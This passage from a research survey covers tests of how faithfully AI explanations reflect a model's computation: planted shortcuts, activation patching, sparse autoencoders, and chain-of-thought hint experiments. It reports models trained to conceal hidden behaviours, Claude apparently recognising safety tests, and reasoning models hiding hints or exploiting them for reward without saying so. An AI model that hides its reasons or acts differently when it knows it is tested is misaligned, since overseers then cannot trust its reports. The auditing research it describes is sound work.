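| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Chefer LRP (made for transformers) | 98% | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| BagNet | Built in | 100% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| B-cos, on ResNet-50 | Built in | 96% | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| ProtoPNet, on ResNet-50 | Built in | 94% | −0.52 | 0.48 |

Constrained models came first and last. BagNet, the small-patch network, had the best overall score and lost no accuracy, although it had on real birds. The B-cos network's explanation ranked the parts better than either method shown for the ordinary ResNet-50, but the network was four points less accurate. ProtoPNet was six points less accurate, and its explanations tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. Only 510 of 1,000 matched patches shared a body part with their prototype, and 26% contained no part of the bird.

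Hesse and colleagues had to convert prototypes into scores for body parts, and they warn against reading too much into comparisons between different kinds of explanation. Their measure of importance also removes one part at a time, so two redundant parts would both look unimportant, as "superb" and "wonderful" did under occlusion. Still, the highest correlation in the study was only 0.58. Many explanations highlighted the right parts but did not reliably show which ones mattered most.

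### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

The researchers in these tests know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

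To check that a network relied on the planted feature, the researchers added the feature to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the feature if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the planted class. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted feature.

They then compared each saliency map for a tagged picture with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical, while unrelated images usually score below 0.1.

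| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On dog photographs, the gradient method's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal network. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods did so reliably.

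*Feature salience* (2026) found similar false alarms. Each network was trained on pictures with a watermark that predicted the class, pictures with a watermark that didn't, or pictures without watermarks. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in every case, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge filter. Some of the maps may still be right, because a network may react to a watermark that was useless in training. Adebayo and colleagues' check rules out that explanation more directly, since adding the tag rarely changed their normal networks' predictions.

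Adebayo and colleagues simulated a user who doesn't suspect a shortcut by comparing maps from shortcut and normal networks on pictures without the planted feature. They concluded that the maps gave no clear sign of the shortcut. This test is demanding because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, whereas a hospital's own scans would often include tagged ones. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may detect an unknown one. But a hospital that doesn't suspect a shortcut is unlikely to have a second network known to be free of it.

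Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so people became more doubtful but did not clearly reject it. Telling participants about possible shortcuts lowered the median to 2, but only with TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user names and so requires the user to think of the shortcut first.

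Averaging saliency maps over many pictures may help reveal shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks that distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark planted in varying shares of the training pictures. When 25% of the training pictures had the watermark, accuracy differed by only 3.6 points between test pictures with and without it, but its average importance rank was already about 2.3 among 12 kinds of image segment. The method can thus reveal a shortcut before it greatly affects accuracy. In this ranking test, however, the watermark was already one of the 12 kinds of segment and appeared in every picture.

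### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one word meant that the label was positive and another that it was negative. In the second, these words determined the label only if a third word was also present. In the third, the order of two words determined the label. They trained two kinds of network, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads one word at a time), on three datasets with each version of the shortcut, which gave 18 networks.

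Each network was at least 99.7% accurate on new texts whose labels depended only on the planted words. Networks trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top in the film-review sentences of SST-2.

| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
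|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient, average | 28% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
| Gradient × input | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| LIME | 100% | 85% | 98% | 77% |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which must be reduced to one score. If the list is (3, −3), its average is 0 and its length is about 4.2. For BERT, the choice between average and length separated a nearly perfect method from a poor one. Gradient × input was excellent on the LSTM and poor on BERT. Even on the LSTM, it found every planted word in the longer IMDB reviews but only 35% of the words when the shortcut also required a third word. These figures come from one training run per network, so small differences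 mean little.

The same test can be run on constrained text models. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. A network with attention learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. Over 11 training runs, however, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words, so anyone reading the attention weights would have missed their importance.

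Rationale selectors did much better and nearly always chose the articles. But when the articles in only one half of a review matched the label, the selectors often included useless articles from the other half. The second network received all the selected words but used only some of them, and the rationale did not show which.

### Behaviours planted in language models

Researchers now plant whole behaviours in large language models, as well as words. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that have hidden behaviours and are trained not to admit to them. An automated investigator tries to find each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that use the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones that use other language models to write varied prompts. Some tools that did well when tested on their own did not help the investigator.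 These results measure how useful a tool is to the investigator, which is different from how faithful it is.

Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that training a model on such a narrow task can affect the results, and that it's unclear whether those results apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

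Checking that the planted behaviour is present is as important for language models as for bird classifiers. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. A failure on any of the other six might have been due to the model rather than the method being tested.

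Planted facts can also test explanations that trace an output to training documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trained language models on invented facts, so only the documents stating a fact could have taught it. In one example, a standard method ranked the correct document 582nd out of 1,000. As with BERT's gradients, a technical detail determined whether the explanation was right, since changing the formula for the loss moved the document to first place.

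### From planted features to natural ones

If a network demonstrably relies on a watermark and a map misses it, the map is wrong about that network. Finding the watermark is harder to generalise from, because a watermark is compact, has sharp edges and stays in one place. Many natural cues, such as the noise of a particular scanner or the overall tone of a review, are spread across the whole input. Adebayo and colleagues' methods found tags but did poorly with blur, which suggests that success with a watermark is weak evidence of success with diffuse cues.

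Rankings of methods don't carry over well from one network to another either. In the FunnyBirds results, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead of integrated gradients on VGG16 and well behind on the other two networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight image networks, including several recent transformers, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold for transformers. It used ordinary photographs with no planted answer. Some of its tests check whether a map highlights the object, which doesn't measure faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background.

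A method that is nearly perfect at finding planted words can't be assumed to be the best on natural ones. The length of the gradient was the best way to find planted words in BERT, but gradients did much worse than leave-one-out when Madsen, Reddy and Chandar masked words in ordinary film reviews. Gradient × input did badly in both tests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and measures, and the masking test favours signed methods.

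Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that before developers explain the network they intend to use, they train similar networks that are guaranteed to rely on known features and try the explanation method on those. A hospital worried about scanner differences could add faint noise to some of its own scans and train a network with the same architecture to rely on it. If the explanation maps don't highlight the noise, the hospital should not rely on them to rule out a scanner shortcut. If they do, the hospital has some reason to trust them for that kind of shortcut, but it still needs to test them on networks that ignore the noise, because maps that always highlight it can't show whether a network uses it.

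## Faithfulness tests that intervene inside the network

The tests described so far change a network's input or its training data. Researchers can also change numbers inside the network while it runs to check claims about how it reaches an output. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these internal computations, now has methods that work on models with billions of parameters.

### Presence and use

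To build a probe, researchers record a network's activations at one layer for thousands of sentences and train a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as each word's part of speech. If the classifier is accurate on new sentences, the activations carry that information. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found a great deal of information this way. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from such results. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

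Suppose a classifier of film reviews has two internal numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. The second, h₂, is 1 if the review names the director. The output is

score = 4h₁ − 2 + 0 × h₂.

A probe can predict from h₂ with perfect accuracy whether the review names the director. But changing h₂ from 1 to 0 doesn't change the score, so the classifier doesn't use it. The information may be left over from the input. To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers have to change that activation and see whether the output changes.

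### Activation patching

The usual way to do this is activation patching, which replaces one activation with the value it takes on a different input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark around this method, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its tasks is to complete sentences with the right name, and a test with invented scores would go like this:

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The result is 3.0, so the model favours "Mary".
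2. Run it on a second sentence, the counterfactual, in which Mary gives the apple. The result is −3.0, because the model now favours "John". Store the activations.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the output of one component with its stored value from the second run.
4. Measure the change. If the result falls from 3.0 to 1.0, the component carries information that moves the answer by 2.0.

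Patching replaces a component's activation with one the component produces on another ordinary sentence, which is an advantage over setting it to zero or adding noise. The combination of activations may still be unusual, since the others come from a different sentence. Like occlusion, patching can also miss a component if another one performs the same function.

Testing each connection requires a separate run, which would take too long in a large model. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. The estimate is more accurate if they average the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does.

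### How faithful a circuit is

Once researchers know which components matter most, they can propose a circuit and test it as a whole. They ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with values that carry no information about the task, and check how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated),

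where each term is a score like the one above. If the circuit scores 2.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the full model 3.0, faithfulness is

(2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The circuit recovers 80% of the difference that the full model makes. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit scores the same as the full model on this task.

The result depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Suppose the figures above come from replacing each one with its average over many sentences. If the researchers use activations from the counterfactual sentence instead, the fully ablated model acts as if it had read that sentence and scores −3.0. The rest of the network now pushes the circuit towards "John", so the circuit might score only 0. Its faithfulness is then (0 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.5, although neither the circuit nor the model has changed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are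 not Robust* (2024) examined three published circuits and found that small, reasonable changes in method often led to significantly different scores.

The choice of counterfactual also changes what the test measures. If the second sentence contained a random name instead of swapping Mary and John, the test would measure how the model ranks Mary above the random name, and a circuit could pass without distinguishing Mary from John. Readers can therefore learn little from a faithfulness score without knowing both the ablation and the counterfactual.

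A circuit's faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out a component that hurts performance, it might score 3.3, for a faithfulness of 1.12. Such a circuit is useful for finding what helps the model, but it is an inaccurate description of how the model behaves. Mueller and colleagues therefore evaluate circuits for these two purposes separately. To measure how accurately circuits describe the model's behavior, they test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and average the distance between faithfulness and 1, so zero is best. The table compares random circuits with a gradient-based method that did well overall, using Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters.

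| Task | Random circuits | Gradient-based circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Adding and subtracting | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| School science, easier questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| School science, harder questions | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The method clearly finds parts of the model that matter. On the first two tasks, circuits with a few per cent of the connections must behave much like the full model, or the average would be higher. A score of 0.22 is harder to interpret. It could mean that a circuit needs about a fifth of the connections to work, and nobody could understand a circuit that large in a model of this size.

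Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to use a known circuit, then checked how often each method ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it. The best method scored 81%. Patching each connection exactly, instead of estimating the effect, scored 28%, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that exact patching gives such weak results because it is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone.

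### Testing for a named step

A circuit shows where a computation happens, but people usually also want to know what the circuit computes. Researchers can test a specific guess about this. For example, a person adding 17 and 25 carries a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, part of its activations should record whether there is a carry. Adding 30 and 47 needs no carry, so if researchers copy that part of the activations from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25", the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

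The methods in the benchmark mostly fail to find a carry in the models. The best one learns which directions in the activations to swap. In Llama 3.1, its swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time on average, and 65% at the best layer. In Gemma 2, a smaller model from Google, all the methods did no better than chance. The models may not carry at all, or they may store the carry in a form that these methods can't find.

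Multiple-choice questions gave better results. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. On the easier science questions, swapping the position in Llama 3.1 gave the predicted letter 74% of the time on average, and 84% at the best layer. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but only for questions the model answers correctly, since Mueller and colleagues excluded the rest. Explaining the model's mistakes would require a different test.

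Methods have since improved. In a competition based on the benchmark, methods that allow non-linear relations between activations and steps did substantially better (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). Because these methods are more flexible, they can more easily fit a step that the model doesn't really perform, so it matters more that they succeed on new examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

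These tests require someone to guess a step in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead produce a list of candidate concepts from the activations alone. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction, each z is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Standard training minimises

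reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths.

A larger λ gives fewer active directions and a less accurate copy. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction and give it a name such as "legal terms".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained several sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2. At one layer, where each activation is a list of 2,304 numbers, the autoencoder's dictionary had 73,728 directions. With about 160 directions active at a time, the reconstruction captured 85% of the variance in the activations. That figure doesn't measure how well the reconstruction preserves the computation that uses the activations, and a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses those directions.

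The evidence comes from artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at once. In the more realistic version, where some directions are common and most are rare, four types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. In a simpler version, where all directions were equally common, the fourth type found nearly all of them, while at least one of the others found only three directions.

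Nobody knows the true directions in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three deliberately weakened versions. In the first, the directions are random and stay fixed during training. In the second, they start out random and can change only slightly. In the third, each feature responds to a random pattern. In the table, detection is how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language. Editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still indicating that people there speak French.

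| Sparse autoencoder | Variance captured | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random response patterns | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions written by a language model also predicted when a feature would be active about as accurately for near-random directions (88%) as for trained ones (90%). These results badly weaken the usual evidence that sparse autoencoders find meaningful concepts. With tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance.

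However, Korznikov and colleagues overstate the match. Across several models and layers, trained autoencoders captured significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20. The strongest baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 can stay within the permitted distance of its starting point and still have a learned part of length 0.6, and the rest of that autoencoder trains as usual. When they allowed less movement, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. They describe the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict against the autoencoders themselves, which seems right.

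The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark gives a more direct reason to doubt sparse autoencoders. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the position step in Gemma 2 on the easier science questions, swapping sparse autoencoder features worked 54% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the model's raw units and 76% for the learned directions. A sparse autoencoder might still suggest concepts nobody had thought of, but each concept has to pass its own intervention test.

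### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used similar features to trace a whole computation. Their papers *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describe replacing part of the network with a substitute that computes each layer's contribution from sparse features. For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph whose arrows show how much each active feature adds to later features and to the output. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". To test the graph, they replaced the Texas features with California features inside the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

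For an 18-layer test model, the largest version of the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. The researchers add an error term at each step so that the graph reproduces the original output, but nobody can interpret those terms, much like the residual in Steerling-8B. The graph also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another.

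Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they saw only a small part of what the model does. That is enough to study an interesting behaviour, but a lender or hospital that has to explain every output would need far more.

### Swapping concepts in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues link a model's activations to the words it might say. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the activations affects the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives them one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "soccer" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce "soccer" now or later. They call the method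 the Jacobian lens because a Jacobian is a table of such effects.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the swapped-in word was among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

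One result shows the difference between information a network contains and information it uses. The researchers recorded the model's full representation of each concept and split it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder at equal strength succeeded only 5% of the time, and this fell to zero when they also held the lens directions fixed. A probe trained on the remainder might well identify the concept, even though that part hardly affects what the model reports.

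Some of this success follows from the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. The success is also mainly in explaining the model's reports. When they gave the model a passage that called for an adjective next, it supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word appeared only when they asked the model to name the part of speech. So a concept's absence from the lens doesn't prove that the model isn't using it. The lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

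In some safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing such directions could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. This is causal evidence that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which its output alone would not have revealed. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

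### Several explanations of one network

Researchers can also find too many explanations for the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right output without the rest of the network.

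They then looked for logical steps that fitted the activations in each circuit. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same outputs through different steps. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, more than 45,000 in total. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't single out one explanation either. They tried two algorithms and found both, in 159 places altogether, and every match passed the same kind of swap test as the carry in addition.

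Here, many incompatible accounts of one model pass the same tests, whereas a Rashomon set contains many models that fit the same data. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Sparse autoencoders have a version of this problem too. Korznikov and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

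One reply is that toy networks exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can pass by luck. Training the network on several functions together reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but say this still has to be shown. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They think it may help to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on their weight-sparse transformers. They removed only the circuit, and performance collapsed.

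Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Some researchers gave this reply when others objected that a swap can activate a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The reply is good for someone who wants to steer a model, but less good for a patient who asks why a network found pneumonia, because a dormant pathway played no part in her diagnosis.

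The problem also matters less for narrow questions. Removing a particular unit from the full XOR network has one definite effect on the output, however many explanations fit the activations. The interpretation, such as whether that unit computes "A or B", remains open. A patching result is therefore more reliable than the diagram researchers draw from it.

### Image networks

The search for circuits began with image networks, where researchers found that early layers detect edges and deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns. Patching also works on these networks. To find out how a hospital's network uses the word "portable" on an X-ray, researchers could run the network on the same image with and without the word, and copy activations from one run to the other layer by layer. This would show where the word starts to affect the diagnosis. They would still need to edit the image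 realistically to get the second set of activations.

There is less evidence on how well such methods work for images than for text. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark contains only text tasks. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random sparse autoencoders on CLIP, but only by looking at the pictures that activated each feature. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers they examined, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, so having many explanations isn't limited to logic puzzles.

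### Questions that interventions can answer

Researchers can now determine whether a particular activation in a large language model affects a particular output on a given set of prompts. They can also determine whether a chosen part of the network is enough for a narrow task, and whether the model would have acted differently if it had represented one concept instead of another, as with soccer and rugby. These tests give causal results about models too complicated for anyone to read, and they need no retraining. But they require access to the model's internals, so customers who can only send prompts can't run them.

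Showing that a concept has no influence is much harder than showing that it has some. Removing one direction may leave another that has the same effect, and the lens didn't show "adjective" even while the model was selecting one. A single successful swap would show that a hospital's model uses a patient's race, but an auditor who finds no sign of race in the model can't conclude that the model ignores it.

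Long answers are a problem here, as they were for Steerling-8B. Each attribution graph covers one short prompt, and the benchmark's tasks end in a name, a number or a letter. For a 2,000-token solution, the model's written reasoning is usually the only account that covers every step.

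## Tests of the reasons a language model writes

Whether a language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be trusted as an explanation of its answer depends on how well the text reflects what determined that answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) sampled 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that almost a quarter, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI, treated it as a way to make models interpretable, a view the paper disputes.

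### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer. It computes each new word from all the text so far, so the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can change the answer. But the model may reach the same answer from the question alone, whatever the reasoning contains.

An explanation requested after a model has answered can't have affected the answer. If a loan applicant asks a model why it refused her, the model writes new text that fits the conversation. That text may describe the earlier computation correctly, but ordinary training doesn't check whether it does.

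Developers train reasoning models to write a long reasoning text before a shorter visible answer. The answer often includes reasons too, and these may differ from the ones in the reasoning text.

### The hint experiment

In the most common test, researchers add a known cause to the input, much as in the watermark tests on images. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

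Suppose a model answers 100 questions with and without hints. With the hint, 40 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases. The rate is

12 / 40 = 30%.

The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* argues against excluding such cases, since many models also fail to mention a misleading cue when they keep their correct answer. But a cue that didn't change the answer may have played no part in it, so these omissions are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness.

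Some switches would happen without a hint, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose each question has four options, and six of the 100 answers move to one of the two options that are neither the original choice nor the hint. That is three per option, so about three of the 40 switches to the hinted option may also be due to chance. If the model doesn't mention the hint in any of those three, the corrected rate is 12 / 37, or 32%.

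### Results from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues compared prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as a claim that an expert favoured a certain answer. The feature changed the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this refutes the simplest picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

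Researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint.

| Hint | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | A user or a Stanford professor favours an option |
| Earlier answer | The conversation shows the model already choosing that option |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks an option in ten worked examples and in the new question |
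| Metadata | A block of data about the question includes an answer |
| Grader code | A piece of checking code reveals which option it accepts |
| Unauthorised access | A note gives the answer and describes it as improperly obtained |

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so greater length is not a sign that a model has disclosed the hint. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

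Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Across 498 questions, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which the written reasoning included the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The share was lowest when the hint was an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by a user's suggestion (53.9%).

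A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The answers may also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of what the reasoning contains. A customer who sees only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

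Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints, which would make the test uninformative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this claim on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that every Claude model still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less than those in the 2025 study. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints unusually often and rarely mentioned them. An automated research system ran the human-designed experiments, and the post's author estimates about an 85% chance that the basic conclusions are right.

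All thirty models were more open about using wrong hints than correct ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because correct hints are tested only on questions the model first got wrong, and the model may solve some of these on its second attempt without relying on the hint. When the researchers dropped every question that a model ever answered correctly without a hint, the median difference fell to 19 points, but every model was still more open about wrong hints.

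The percentages also depend on how the reasoning is judged. When Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the rate was close to the one Anthropic published, but Claude Opus 4.8 found the same texts much more faithful. Young cites a similar problem, in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparisons between models are therefore safer within a study than across studies. For many of the newest models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the reasoning mentioned.

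### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the reasoning

A hint experiment checks whether the reasoning leaves something out. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they altered the reasoning and had the model answer again, using a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

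One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. It asks what share of the population has at least four. The model's reasoning multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 and reaches 7.2%, which is one of the options. The researchers tested such reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. When 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.
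- They replaced the whole text with dots, to test whether extra computing time alone improves the answer.
- They reworded it, to test whether the choice of words carries hidden information.

The table shows five of the eight sets. The two sensitivity scores measure how often the answer changed after a cut or a mistake, averaged over its possible positions. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

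| Questions | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

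On algebra questions, the written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On easy science questions it hardly mattered, because the model could already answer them correctly without it. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so neither extra computing time nor a code hidden in the wording explains why reasoning helped.

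On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their reasoning, probably because they could answer more questions without it. The same test would therefore need harder questions to be informative about today's much stronger models. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) made answers depend more on the reasoning by having the model split a question into smaller ones. Researchers can also check inside the network for an early decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study in which probes found that models had settled on an answer long before they finished reasoning.

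A model may know an answer and still give a correct argument for it, so low sensitivity doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. Reasoning can also be incomplete despite high sensitivity. For example, a professor's hint might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, which might then produce the answer B. Cutting the argument would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass the test even though it never mentions the professor.

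*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into a model's reasoning with an instruction to leave out something expected, such as Einstein, and a reason for doing so. The researchers then check whether the model discloses that reason. The inserted sentences changed the outputs, but the models didn't disclose the reason.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

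If an explanation correctly describes why a model gave an answer, it should help a reader predict what the model will do when the question changes. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which a predictor, often another language model, sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question. It predicts the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

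For example, a lending model might refuse an applicant, with the explanation that her debts exceed half her income. A predictor who reads this should expect approval if the altered application halves her debts, and another refusal if it changes only her job. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is nine percentage points, and they have removed 30% of the errors (9 / 30).

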